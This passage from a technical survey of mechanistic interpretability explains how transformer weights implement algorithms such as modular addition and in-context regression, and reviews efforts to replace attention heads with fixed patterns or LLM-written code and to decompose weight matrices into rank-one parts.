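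Writing each proof by hand limits the method to small models. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines an automatic version based on a crosscoder, a dictionary of features that describes all layers of a network at once. On a language model with 33 million parameters, this version gives meaningful bounds within a single MLP layer but not for the whole model. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) scales to pretrained transformers by proving narrower guarantees, which cover a mechanism only on inputs within a set distance of a known input.

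### Sines and cosines

In modular addition, a model receives two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and must output the remainder when $a+b$ is divided by $p$. With $p=59$, for example, 40 and 30 give 11. Nanda and colleagues analyzed a one-layer transformer trained on this task in 2023 and found that it represents each number by sines and cosines at a few frequencies. The logit of a candidate answer $c$ is roughly

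$$\sum_k\cos\big(k(a+b-c)\big)$$

Every term is at its maximum when $c$ is the right answer. A single frequency would separate the answers poorly. At $k=2\pi\times12/59$, an answer that is off by five scores 0.994, and the right answer scores 1. With equal weights on the frequencies 12, 18, 21 and 22, the same wrong answer scores 0.85 and the right one scores 4.

This account left the MLP unexplained, and later work showed that it wasn't the only possible algorithm. Nanda and colleagues' version, the "clock", multiplies the two numbers' waves together. Zhong and colleagues found another in 2023, the "pizza", in models whose attention is fixed at one half for each number. Averaging the two representations gives

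$$\tfrac12(\cos ka+\cos kb)=\cos\tfrac{k(a-b)}2\,\cos\tfrac{k(a+b)}2$$

and the MLP then doubles the frequency of the second factor, turning $k(a+b)/2$ into $k(a+b)$. The size of the first factor still scales the logits, which is a weakness. If $a$ and $b$ differ by 27, the factor at frequency 12 is only 0.03.

Zhong and colleagues established the doubling by running the MLP on every input. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, explained how the MLP does it. Each neuron responds to a wave with its own phase $\phi$, and its effect on the logits is a wave with almost exactly twice that phase. Adding up the neurons approximates an integral:

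$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\max\!\Big(0,\cos\!\big(\tfrac k2(a+b)+\phi\big)\Big)\cos(kc+2\phi)\,d\phi=\tfrac23\cos\big(k(a+b-c)\big)$$

Each neuron acts like one rectangle in a sum that estimates the area under a curve. In the main model, the sum's actual error is 3% to 5%, but Yip and colleagues could only prove error limits of 48% to 70% from the weights without running every input. Any limit below 100% shows that the integral explains part of the MLP's behaviour, but much of the accuracy remains unexplained. The limits apply to the MLP's estimate of the integral, not to the accuracy of the whole model.

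Yip and colleagues also resolved a contradiction. The "pizza" formula explained 86% of the variation in the model's logits, but the "clock" formula explained 98%, even though this model was supposed to use the pizza algorithm. The reason is that most neurons also carry a weaker wave at twice their main frequency. It adds a term proportional to

$$-\cos\big(k(a-b)\big)\cos\big(k(a+b-c)\big)$$

For numbers that differ by 27, this term is almost at full strength at frequency 12, where the main term is nearly zero. Fitting the logits alone would have led to the wrong algorithm.

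In 100 of the 151 models that Yip and colleagues trained, every neuron's main frequency was the same on its input and output sides.

### Diagonal matrices in linear regression

*In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (He, Pan and colleagues, 2025) investigates why training produces simple matrices. Its one-layer transformers receive example pairs $(x_\ell,y_\ell)$ that follow an unknown, noisy linear rule, and must predict $y$ for a new input $x_q$. The part of the QK matrix that compares the new input with the examples becomes a scaled identity, so a head scores each example by $\omega\,x_q\cdot x_\ell$. Some heads learn a positive $\omega$ and attend to similar examples, while others learn a negative $\omega$ of about the same size and attend to dissimilar ones. Each head's output weight has the same sign as its $\omega$, and the output weights add up to about zero.

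Take the examples (1, 2) and (−1, −2), which follow the rule $y=2x$, and a new input of 0.5. The positive head has $\omega = 0.1$ and an output weight of 5, and the negative head has $\omega = -0.1$ and an output weight of −5. The positive head weights the two examples by 0.525 and 0.475, so its average $y$ is 0.1 and it contributes 5 × 0.1 = 0.5. The negative head reverses the weights, so its average is −0.1 and it contributes −5 × −0.1 = 0.5. The two contributions add up to a prediction of 1, which is correct.

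For small $\omega$, softmax is almost linear. With $L$ examples and output weights $\pm v$, a pair of heads computes approximately

$$\frac{2v\omega}{L}\sum_{\ell}y_\ell\,(x_\ell-\bar x)\cdot x_q$$

where $\bar x$ is the average example input. Apart from the subtraction of $\bar x$, this is the prediction after one step of gradient descent on the examples, starting from a rule that always predicts zero. A single head can't cancel the nonlinear part of softmax in this way, and He and colleagues found that it predicts less accurately.

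Experiments can show that the trained matrices are diagonal, and the derivation explains why and when they shouldn't be. This pattern appears when the input coordinates are independent and have equal variance. Otherwise, the QK matrix adapts to their covariance, and the heads learn a gradient step adjusted to match.

*Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) sets up a similar analysis for the shifted identity task, in which the model outputs the previous input at every position. It compares softmax with linear attention to isolate the effect of softmax on how the pattern emerges during training.

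### Lookup tables and the first steps of training

A matrix can also store a list of associations with no overall pattern. To map each input vector $e_a$ to an output vector $u_{b}$, add up one outer product per pair:

$$W=\sum_{(a,b)}u_{b}\,e_a^\top$$

If the input vectors are orthogonal and have length 1, $We_a$ equals exactly $u_b$. Random vectors in many dimensions are nearly orthogonal, so the table still works when it holds more pairs than the matrix has dimensions. If a 256 × 256 matrix stores 1,000 random pairs, the right output for a stored input scores about 1, and the wrong ones typically score within 0.15 of zero. *Birth of a Transformer* (Bietti et al., 2023) uses this view of weight matrices as memories to analyze how transformers learn which tokens follow which.

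Im, Oh and colleagues (2026) note in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* that earlier analyses of this kind often froze some weights or trained the parts one after another. They instead study attention-only transformers whose weights all train together on ordinary text. The residual stream in these models has one coordinate per vocabulary token, so every weight matrix except the position weights is already a token table.

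All the weights start at or near zero, so the model first gives every token the same probability. Starting from exactly zero, with learning rate $\eta$, the first update sets the output matrix to

$$W_O=\eta\cdot\text{average of }x\,(y-\tfrac1{|\mathcal V|}\mathbf 1)^\top$$

where $x$ is the one-hot vector of the current token, $y$ is that of the next token and $|\mathcal V|$ is the vocabulary size. This is a lookup table made of outer products. If the training text is "b o r o" and the vocabulary is b, o, r, t, the row for "b" becomes $\eta$ times $(-\tfrac1{12},\tfrac14,-\tfrac1{12},-\tfrac1{12})$, which favours "o".

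Im and colleagues show that three tables of text statistics are enough to describe the main part of every weight matrix early in training:

- **The bigram mapping** records which token comes directly after which. In a collection of children's stories, "red" leads to "truck" and "balloon".
- **The interchangeability mapping** links tokens that tend to follow the same words, such as "happy" and "sad".
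- **The context mapping** links a token to those that appear anywhere earlier in the text, such as "fish" to "pond".

The output matrix first takes the form of the bigram mapping. The value matrix, which in this model includes the head's output matrix, combines the context and bigram mappings. The QK matrix combines all three, and gives an earlier token a high score if that token helps predict what usually follows the current one. The matrices develop in a fixed order because the value matrix can't change until the output matrix is nonzero, and the QK matrix can't change until the value matrix is nonzero. After five updates at a learning rate of 0.005, the predicted multipliers are 0.025 for the output matrix, 0.00025 for the value matrix and about 0.00000002 for the QK matrix.

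Im and colleagues compared these predictions with a three-layer model trained on the stories, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two matrices have exactly the same pattern. They also trained a second model ten times as fast. Its loss was 5.349 before they removed the predicted part of one matrix at a time.

| Matrix | Lowest cosine similarity, slow training | Loss after removal, fast training |
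|---|---|---|
| Attention (QK) | 0.9995 | 5.350 to 5.361 |
| Value | 0.9992 | 6.19 to 6.53 |
| Output | 0.9985 | 8.29 |

The attention matrices have the closest fit, yet removing their predicted part barely changes the loss.

The theorem guarantees much less than the agreement shown in the table. In the slow-training setup, its conditions hold for only the first five updates, and the error it allows in the QK matrix is hundreds of times larger than the predicted term. The close match over about 3,200 updates is therefore an experimental result. In the faster run, every cosine similarity was still above 0.7 after 100 passes through the data. At 0.7, the predicted pattern accounts for about half of a matrix's squared size. After those 100 passes, the model was still weak, with a perplexity of about 210 on a vocabulary of 3,000 words.

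The test on Pythia-1.4B, an ordinary language model, was less direct because the model's weights aren't token tables. Im and colleagues fed in one token at a time, averaged the QK matrices across each layer's heads, and compared the resulting correlations between tokens with the predicted ones. They report strong agreement early in training in every layer except the first, where the attention weights did not match the predictions. The weights then drifted away from the predictions, beginning with the earlier layers, so the theory describes the final weights less well.

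### Which of these structures the primitive library contains

The library that Huang, Bakalova and colleagues use for D-RASP programs consists mostly of diagonals, shifts and a few special patterns. It covers some of the structures above.

| Learned structure | Closest primitive | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Diagonal | Groups of related tokens that promote each other |
| Ordering by size | The ramp $j/m$ | Nothing essential for finding the largest number |
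| Sines and cosines | None | Waves over token values, and an MLP that doubles their frequency |
| Similarity in regression | Diagonal | A negative version, and a small scale |
| Text statistics | None | Tables of associations between words |

The ramp would work well in the models that find the largest number, because the library's multiplication by 10,000 would put all the attention on that number.

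The same multiplication would ruin the regression model's predictions. In the example with the rule $y=2x$, each head would put all its attention on one example, and the model would predict 20 instead of 1. It would also predict 20 for almost any other positive input. This algorithm depends on the scale of the identity matrix, which a label such as "k == q" omits.

The tables of text statistics depend on the training text, so no small library could contain them. A derivation can still describe such a table briefly by giving the method for calculating it. For example, the bigram mapping for a vocabulary of 3,000 words has nine million entries, but anyone with the text can reproduce it by counting how often each word follows another.

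## Replacing attention patterns in pretrained language models with code

The networks in the previous section are small enough to analyse one matrix at a time. Pretrained language models have hundreds of heads, and several groups have taken the less demanding approach of replacing only a head's attention pattern and keeping its learned OV matrix. The substitute is either a fixed pattern or a program that computes a new pattern for each text.

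### Fixed patterns in translation models

Some early evidence that simple patterns might be enough came from translation models, which have an encoder to read the source sentence and a decoder to write the translation. In *Fixed Encoder Self-Attention Patterns in Transformer-Based Machine Translation*, Raganato, Scherrer and Tiedemann (2020) gave seven of the eight heads in every encoder layer a fixed pattern before training. Three of the patterns attend to the previous, current or next token. The other four spread their weight over the words further to the left, the words further to the right, or the whole sentence with more weight towards one end. For the words on the left, the weights grow as 1, 8, 27 and so on towards the current word, so with three words the nearest gets 27/36, or 75%.

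These models translated about as well as ordinary ones. They scored 24.6 from English to German on BLEU, a 0-to-100 measure of overlap with a human translation, compared with 25.0 for the ordinary model. They scored 29.2 from Vietnamese to English, with only 133,000 training sentences, compared with 26.2. Switching off the previous-token pattern after training lowered BLEU by about 3 points, while switching off the current-token pattern barely lowered it, probably because the residual stream already carries the current token.

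*Hard-Coded Gaussian Attention for Neural Machine Translation* (You, Sun and Iyyer, 2020) fixed the decoder's self-attention as well. Each head has a bell-shaped pattern centred on the previous, current or next token, with a weight of 0.40 at the centre and 0.24 on either side. On a large English–German dataset, this lowered BLEU only from 26.8 to 26.3. But also fixing the cross-attention, through which the decoder reads the source sentence, lowered the score to 21.7. The decoder has to find the source word it should translate next, and that word's position varies from sentence to sentence.

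In both studies, the rest of the network adapted to the fixed patterns during training, so the results show that a transformer can work with such patterns, but not what the heads of an ordinary model do.

### Average patterns

In *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?* (2022), Hassid, Peng and colleagues tested BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa after ordinary training. These models read a whole text at once instead of predicting the next token. The researchers averaged each head's attention pattern over many texts and used the average for every input. They kept the models' weights fixed and trained a small classifier on top for each task. Replacing every pattern lowered scores by 8% on average, and replacing half of the patterns usually lowered them only slightly.

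The table gives results for the smaller RoBERTa model with all its heads replaced by their averages or deleted. The scores are on different scales, but 1 is perfect on each.

| Task | Original | Average patterns | All heads deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| Judging whether a film review is positive | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Finding names | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.57 |
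| Labelling parts of speech | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.87 |

Classifying film reviews and tagging parts of speech require little attention, so the small losses on those tasks are weak evidence that average patterns can replace computed ones. Finding names is a better test because deleting attention greatly reduces performance, and using the average patterns instead prevents most of that loss. The stronger models lost more from the replacement than the weaker ones. The losses were also much larger when predicting hidden words, the task the models were trained on, where log perplexity rose by 1 to 1.5.

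Li, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, did the same to models that predict the next token, mainly to make training faster. They chose the heads whose patterns varied least between texts, and described each average pattern with two lists of numbers:

$$\hat A_{ij}\propto e^{\alpha(j)+\rho(i-j)}$$

Here $\alpha(j)$ is the contribution of position $j$ to the head's attention, and $\rho(i-j)$ is the contribution of the distance $i-j$. A large $\alpha(1)$ produces attention to the first token, and a large $\rho(1)$ produces attention to the previous one. With 4,096 tokens, the lists of $\alpha$ and $\rho$ values contain 8,192 numbers in total, while the full average pattern has about 8.4 million weights. Using the lists instead of the full average pattern changed final perplexity by less than 0.014%.

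When Li and colleagues replaced a quarter of the heads in a 124-million-parameter model halfway through training, its final perplexity was 0.77% higher. Making the same replacement after training raised perplexity by 8.2%, so the increase in the first case was small mostly because the rest of the model adapted. The patterns themselves contributed little. Replacing half the heads halfway through training raised perplexity by 2.5%, while deleting those same heads raised it by 3.0%.

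### Writing a program for each head

A constant pattern can't depend on the words in the text. Hayes and colleagues wanted patterns that could, so they had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, write a Python function for each head. The function receives the text and returns a complete attention pattern. Here is an invented example:

```
def predict(tokens):
    n = len(tokens)
    A = np.zeros((n, n))
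    for i in range(n):
        marks = [j for j in range(i) if tokens[j] in ".!?"]
        A[i, marks[-1] if marks else 0] = 1.0
    return A
```

Each token attends to the most recent sentence-ending punctuation mark before it, or to the first token if there isn't one. In "Tom ran . He fell", the tokens "He" and "fell" attend to the full stop, and the other three attend to "Tom".

To produce such a function, the researchers ran the model on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and kept the largest 2.5% of the head's attention weights. They listed these as pairs of tokens in a prompt about 4,000 tokens long. Claude's function could use NumPy for arithmetic, and spaCy and NLTK for linguistic analysis. The researchers then compared its pattern $\hat A$ with the real pattern $A$ using the Jensen–Shannon distance:

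$$\tfrac12 D_{KL}(A\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12 D_{KL}(\hat A\,\|\,M),\qquad M=\tfrac12(A+\hat A)$$

The ordinary KL divergence from $A$ to $\hat A$ is infinite if a program gives no weight to a token that the head attends to. Comparing each pattern with their average keeps the distance finite. It is 0 for identical patterns and about 0.69 for patterns with no overlap. If the real weights are (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the program predicts (1, 0, 0), the distance is 0.12.

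Claude then saw the examples on which the function had done best and worst, and got one chance to improve it. The researchers kept whichever version did better on new text. They repeated this for all the heads in BERT-base (144), GPT-2 small (144), TinyLlama (704) and Llama-3.2-3B (672), which gave 1,664 programs. The library cost about $150, or nine cents per head, and came from fewer than 4,000 candidates.

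In the last step, the researchers tried all the programs written for a model on each of its heads, including programs written for other heads. For each head, they chose the program with the highest IoU, the measure of overlap between patterns described earlier.

The program written for a head often isn't the one that scores highest on it. There are between 143 and 703 other programs, so one of them may score slightly higher by chance. Claude also sees only a head's strongest attention weights, while IoU counts all of them, so a program that matches the broad spread of attention can outscore one that matches the strongest weights. Finally, many heads have similar patterns, so a general program such as "attend to the first token" can fit many of them.

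This method resembles the search for D-RASP primitives because it chooses from a shared library. But a program can contain numbers, such as a weight of 0.8 on one token and 0.2 on another, while the primitive matrices have no adjustable numbers, so it is easier to get a good fit with programs.

### What the code leaves in place

If a program predicts the weights $\hat A_{ij}$, the head's output at position $i$ becomes

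$$OV\sum_{j\le i}\hat A_{ij}\,y_j$$

The program replaces the QK matrix, but the OV matrix is still learned, and the vectors $y_j$ still come from the rest of the model. The code therefore shows where the head attends but not what it moves from there. In GPT-2 small, the query and key matrices contain half of a head's weights, and the heads contain a third of the weights in the layers. Replacing the patterns of a quarter of the heads therefore makes $\tfrac14\times\tfrac12\times\tfrac13$, or about 4%, of the layers' weights unnecessary.

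The program also has only the text to work from, whereas a real head computes its scores from the residual stream. To imitate a head that attends to the subject of a sentence, the program has to find the subject again. It can call spaCy to do this, but spaCy's parser is itself a trained model with unreadable weights.

Because the program never reads the residual stream, its pattern stays the same when a researcher changes an earlier layer. The second head of an induction circuit depends on what the first head has stored, and a D-RASP program makes this dependence explicit by using the first head's output as the key. A Python program for the second head could predict the same attention by searching the text for earlier copies of the current token, but then the first head would no longer affect where the second head attends.

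### How closely the programs fit

The best programs have an average IoU of 69% for GPT-2, 74% for TinyLlama and 79% for Llama-3.2-3B. The predicted and real patterns therefore share roughly 82%, 85% and 88% of their weight, by the conversion given earlier. The programs beat random and uniform guesses in every model, but Hayes and colleagues acknowledge that many heads still have an IoU below 40%.

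The averages need some caution because the paper reports them inconsistently. An appendix to the October 2026 version gives lower means for two of the models, 0.61 and 0.67, which the main text doesn't mention. With these means, the patterns would share about 76% and 80% of their weight. The appendix also calls Llama-3.2-3B's scores "generally moderate" compared with GPT-2's, although the main text gives Llama the highest average.

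Hayes and colleagues suggest that fit improves with size because larger models have more heads, each with a narrower function. Attention to the first token could also explain the improvement. If a head gives the first token 82% of its attention, a program that attends only to that token has an IoU of 0.69. In Llama-3.2-3B, a few programs are the best fit for most heads, and the researchers note that many heads attend mainly to the first token and only occasionally do something else.

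The programs fit BERT much worse than the other three models. One reason is that BERT's tokens can attend in both directions. In a ten-token text, this gives 100 pairs of positions to predict instead of 55, and the first row of the pattern is no longer correct automatically. Hayes and colleagues also attribute the worse fit to BERT's training task, filling in hidden words, which they think requires more complicated attention. In one of their examples, the program for a BERT head adds a diagonal line that the real pattern doesn't have.

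But a simple pattern can still have a low IoU. Hassid and colleagues looked at the average attention patterns of RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, and found that about 90% had a diagonal shape, with each token attending mostly to itself or its neighbours. About 40% put most of their weight on the special tokens that mark the beginning and end of the text. Most heads spread their weight over several tokens, and a short program that picks one token would do badly on such a head even if the overall shape were simple.

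### Which programs fit which layers

Hayes and colleagues asked the language model to sort the programs into six types, based on the short description at the top of each. The types that fit best vary with depth.

| Model | Layers × heads | Best-fitting programs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 12 × 12 | First-token programs in the early layers, more syntactic ones in the middle, and linguistic and discourse programs deeper in the model |
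| TinyLlama | 22 × 32 | "Initiation" and "anchoring" programs early, with more variety later |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 × 24 | The same few programs in nearly all layers |
| BERT-base | 12 × 12 | Isolated good matches, mostly with positional and linguistic programs |

Each head gets the type of its best-fitting program, even if the fit is poor. First-token programs dominate in GPT-2's early layers, which are also the layers that the programs fit worst. Some of those heads probably have the first-token label only because no program in the library fit them better. The types are also imprecise because they depend on how Claude described its programs.

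Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, found much less change with depth in a larger model, Mistral-7B, after recording the attention of all 1,024 heads on passages from four novels. With attention sinks such as the first token excluded, tokens within 64 positions of the current one received 48% to 57% of the attention in every group of layers, and content words further back received 18% to 19%. Oskin measured how much attention each kind of token received, while Hayes and colleagues gave each head a single label, which a small shift in the head's mixture could have changed.

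### Running the models with code in place

Hayes and colleagues put the programs into the running models, starting with the heads that had the highest IoU. With a quarter of the heads replaced, perplexity on new TinyStories text rose by as little as 16%. Scores on six multiple-choice benchmarks didn't fall significantly until 30% to 40% of the heads were replaced.

The benchmark result is weak evidence about the programs, because deleting the heads instead gave nearly the same scores. Perplexity is better evidence, because the programs raised it less than deletion did, except for roughly the first quarter of TinyLlama's heads.

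Li and colleagues raised perplexity by 8.2% when they gave a quarter of the heads in a trained model constant attention patterns, which is about half the smallest increase from code. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because they come from different models and texts, and Li and colleagues chose the heads whose patterns varied least. But a program that analyses the text should at least do better than the head's own average pattern, which is the same for every text and is much harder to beat than a random or uniform guess.

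In every model, Hayes and colleagues found a rank correlation stronger than −0.9 between IoU and the rise in perplexity across pairs of heads and programs. First-token heads could explain part of this correlation, because most of them are easy to imitate and harmless to replace.

### Heads that mostly attend to the first token

Softmax weights must add up to one, so a head with no useful information to move still has to attend to some token. In most language models, it can use the first token as an attention sink. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, traced this behavior to a small circuit in two of a model's blocks. They found that it results from the structure of causal attention, in which tokens attend only to themselves and earlier tokens, and doesn't depend on the first token's meaning. A program can predict this attention accurately without describing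 anything the model does with language.

Many heads are idle in this sense. Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, tested 14 models. On average, they could set the outputs of more than 12% of a model's heads to zero and keep its accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, within one percentage point of the original. Checking only for attention to the first token would have missed idle heads that made up more than 7% of all heads. Some of these spread their attention over several tokens with tiny value vectors, so the best sign of an idle head was a small output.

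In *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) deleted the heads that attend most to the marker at the start of the text. The arrows show the change from the original model.

| Model | Pruning ratio | Average benchmark accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 12.5% | 64.8% → 64.1% | 10.2 → 11.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.5% | 64.9% → 64.3% | 17.3 → 19.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 25% | 71.6% → 69.4% | 10.2 → 13.6 |
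| Llama-3.1-8B | 25% | 67.3% → 63.1% | 7.7 → 20.6 |

Accuracy hardly changes at the lower ratio, but perplexity rises in every model, and in Llama it more than doubles. So these heads add almost nothing most of the time, but they matter for prediction on some tokens. A program can do better than deleting the heads by getting those few tokens right, which may partly explain why code did better in GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-3B.

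The location of these heads seems to depend on the model. Sok and colleagues found them mainly in the deeper layers, although Llama-3.1-8B also has some early ones. Oskin found that the share of attention on sinks in Mistral-7B peaked at 84% in layer 2 and was only 35% to 39% in layers 0 and 13. The early position of first-token programs in GPT-2 is therefore not a general rule.

Attention to the first token also helps explain why wrong programs do so much more harm than deletion. When Oskin took the attention that a head gave to sinks and spread it evenly over the last 64 tokens, this did more damage than removing the head, in both layers tested. A program of the wrong type can likewise make an idle head add real content to the residual stream when it would normally add almost nothing. The damage that Hayes and colleagues measured with wrong programs may therefore come mostly from making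 idle heads active. A correct program can pass this test just by keeping attention on the first token.

A head can also be idle on one kind of text and active on another. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues chose which heads to switch off for each input separately, and they describe earlier work on Llama-2-7B in which the effect of removing a head depended on whether the text came from Wikipedia or GitHub. Hayes and colleagues wrote their programs from children's stories and measured perplexity on more such stories. A head that is active mainly on computer code may attend only to the first token in these stories, and a program based on that pattern would be wrong on code.

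Replacing heads in order of IoU puts these easy cases first. Starting with the heads whose deletion raises perplexity the most would be more informative, because a program could then keep perplexity low only by reproducing something the model needs.

### Heads that do several things

Giving each head a single program works best if the head performs only one operation. The census of Mistral-7B suggests that few heads do. Oskin sorted attention into twelve simple operations, including attending to the previous token, to the token after an earlier copy of the current one, and to the start of a sentence. About 60% of attention went to sinks. In the median head, the most common operation accounted for only 23% of the rest, and Oskin classed 1,005 of the 1,024 heads as diffuse. Heads look much more specialized when similar operations are merged into four broad families, with 191 heads attending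 almost entirely to nearby tokens.

A program can combine several operations, so it can represent mixed heads, but IoU gives little reason to include the less common operations. If a head puts 60% of its attention on sinks and 23% of the rest on the previous token, a program that correctly matches only the attention on sinks has an IoU of 0.43. Adding the correct weight on the previous token raises this only to 0.53, although attending to that token may be the head's most important function.

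Some of the most useful heads also seem to rely on information that is hard to get from the text alone. Oskin picked out 16 heads, mostly in the middle layers, that attend to an earlier occurrence of the current word. Copying whatever followed that occurrence is a good way to predict the model's next token. Four simple rules that choose the occurrence from the text alone each recovered little more than half of the heads' improvement. One of these rules, the natural way to write the heads as code, picks the occurrence whose preceding words match the current ones for longest, and it chose the same occurrence as the heads only about half the time.

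## Splitting language-model weights into learned simple parts

Programs for single heads leave most of a network's weights unchanged, and the D-RASP library fits only about a third of the matrices in much smaller models. In another approach, researchers split the trained matrices into simple parts fitted to the network rather than taken from a library, then work out what each part does.

Each part is usually a rank-one matrix $uv^\top$, which multiplies $u$ by the dot product of its input with $v$. Its output therefore depends only on the input's component along $v$ and always lies along $u$. Lookup-table memories also store associations in outer products of this kind.

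### Singular directions

The standard way to split a matrix into rank-one parts is singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes any matrix as

$$M=\sum_k\sigma_k\,u_kv_k^\top$$

The $u_k$ are perpendicular to each other and have length one, and so do the $v_k$. The sizes $\sigma_k$ are the singular values. Applied to a QK matrix, SVD turns the attention score into a sum of matching rules:

$$a_{ij}=\sum_k\sigma_k\,(y_i^\top u_k)(v_k^\top y_j)$$

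In GPT-2 small, each head's QK matrix is 768 × 768 but has rank 64, so the sum has 64 terms.

Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, tested how many of these terms GPT-2 small needs for a given task. They gave every singular direction of the QK, OV and MLP matrices a mask $m_k$ between 0 and 1, and trained the masks to minimize

$$D_{KL}(\text{original}\,\|\,\text{masked})+\lambda\sum_k m_k$$

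The first task, described earlier, is to choose which of two names correctly completes a sentence. The second is to complete "The treaty lasted from the year 1314 to the year 13" so that the treaty ends in a later year than it began. The third is to choose the pronoun that follows "So David is a really great friend, isn't".

| Task | Directions switched off | KL divergence | Accuracy, masked (original) | Exact match |
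|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other name | 91.3% | 0.21 | 70% (79%) | 77% |
| Later year | 95.2% | 0.23 | not reported | 33% |
| Pronoun | 96.8% | 0.13 | 75% (77%) | 86% |

The low match on years may be partly harmless, since many completions are correct and the top one can easily change.

Some of the remaining directions have recognizable roles. Head 9.6 was already known to copy the right name in the first task. One of its QK directions gives names a score of about +3.5 and action words such as "gave" about −4.4. Another responds to names, often more strongly at their first mention. The largest QK direction picks out the first token of the text.

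### Why the largest directions need not be the units

The largest singular value that Ahmad and colleagues list for the pronoun task, 22.07, belongs to an OV direction that promotes "her", "hers" and "herself", yet its learned mask is almost exactly zero. The direction's activation averages 0.755 in prompts about men and 0.774 in prompts about women, so it pushes towards "her" by nearly the same amount in both (16.7 and 17.1). Another direction has a singular value of only 9.15 but keeps a mask of 1, and its activation goes from −0.27 in prompts about men to +0.65 in prompts about women.

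Switching off a direction in an OV or MLP matrix resamples it, giving it the value it has on a similar prompt with a different answer. The larger direction's constant push towards "her" therefore remains, so its zero mask doesn't mean that the model can do without it.

They also tested the pronoun directions by swapping in the average activation for the opposite gender. This changed "he" to "she" in 83.5% of cases but "she" to "he" in only 4.7%. Every prediction reversed, both ways, only when they also multiplied the directions' sizes by five. The directions influence the pronoun but don't fully determine it at their normal strength.

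A more basic problem with SVD is that its directions must be perpendicular, while the network's own need not be. Suppose a matrix is the sum of two equally strong parts. One reads and writes along (1, 0), and the other reads and writes along (0.6, 0.8):

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0.36&0.48\\0.48&0.64\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1.36&0.48\\0.48&0.64\end{pmatrix}$$

SVD splits the sum into a direction proportional to (2, 1) with size 1.6 and one proportional to (1, −2) with size 0.4. The first is a blend of the original parts and the second is a contrast between them, and the first looks four times as important. A network that represents more features than it has dimensions has to use overlapping directions, so SVD will mix them. For a scaled identity matrix, all the singular values are equal, so SVD could return any set of perpendicular directions.

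Size can also distort comparisons between heads. Elhage and colleagues' composition score measures how strongly one head's output feeds into a later head, but it gives more weight to directions with large singular values. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) ignores the singular values and compares only the angles between the spaces that two heads write to and read from. In GPT-2 small, the two measures agree well overall, with rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.89, but among the pairs in the top 3% on either measure, the correlations are only −0.25 to 0.19. The angle-based measure more clearly picks out the connections already known from the name task.

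Singular directions are still useful for tracing why a head attends to a particular token. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) splits the output of every earlier component along the singular directions of the head's QK matrix, then removes the contributions one by one until the attention falls below a threshold. Most of the signals found this way used a single direction. A language model could describe 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small well enough to tell strongly activating texts from random ones, compared with 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B.

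### Choosing parts by their effect on the output

Parameter decomposition allows the parts to overlap and chooses them by the effect of removing them. In its first version, every part was as large as the whole network, so training took a great deal of compute. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) reduced the compute needed by using rank-one parts of individual matrices. *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (2025) used a related method to split a toy network into ten rank-one subnetworks, each corresponding closely to one input feature.

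Bushnaq and colleagues, a team led from the interpretability company Goodfire, extended the approach to a complete language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition, writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces and a remainder:

$$W=\sum_{c=1}^{C}U_cV_c^\top+\Delta$$

There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, so the pieces can represent overlapping features.

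A second neural network reads the model's activations and gives each piece an importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1 at every position in the text. The importance limits how far the piece can be turned down. Its strength is

$$m_c=g_c+(1-g_c)\,r_c,\qquad 0\le r_c\le1$$

A piece with importance 1 stays fully on, while a piece with importance 0 can have any strength from 0 to 1. The model's output should stay the same whatever the values of $r$. The remainder always has importance 0.

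Let $D(r)$ be the KL divergence between the original model and the model with these strengths, and let $F_c=\sum g_c^{\,p}$ be the piece's total importance over all positions in a batch of text. Leaving out constants for averaging, training minimizes

$$\beta_1\max_r D(r)+\beta_2\,\mathbb E_r\,D(r)+\beta_3\sum_cF_c+\beta_4\sum_cF_c\log_2(1+F_c)+\beta_5\|\Delta\|^2$$

In the first term, an adversary chooses $r$ to make the output as wrong as possible. The second term uses random values of $r$. The third keeps the number of important pieces low. The fourth discourages using one piece for two unrelated jobs. One piece that matters at 8 positions adds a penalty of $8\log_2 9\approx25$, while two pieces that each matter at 4 positions add about 19 in total. The last term keeps the remainder small.

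The adversary chooses which unimportant pieces to remove, because removing them all together is too easy a test. Suppose one piece adds 3 to a logit and another subtracts 3. Removing both changes nothing, so both could pass as unimportant, but the adversary can remove just one, which changes the logit by 3. The adversary also rules out a decomposition that memorizes the data by using a separate piece for each training text. That decomposition would work on a text with all the other texts' pieces switched off, but would fail when the adversary switched some of them on.

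### How well the pieces reproduce the model

The 24 decomposed matrices use 9,972 pieces, of which an average of 205 matter at any one position. The table shows the model's loss with different pieces switched on, and how much of the original training it takes to reach the same loss.

| What is switched on | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces, no remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
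| Important pieces, with the others at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with importance above zero | 2.94 | 12% |

The increases in loss look small, but the last row is no better than the original model was after 12% of its training.

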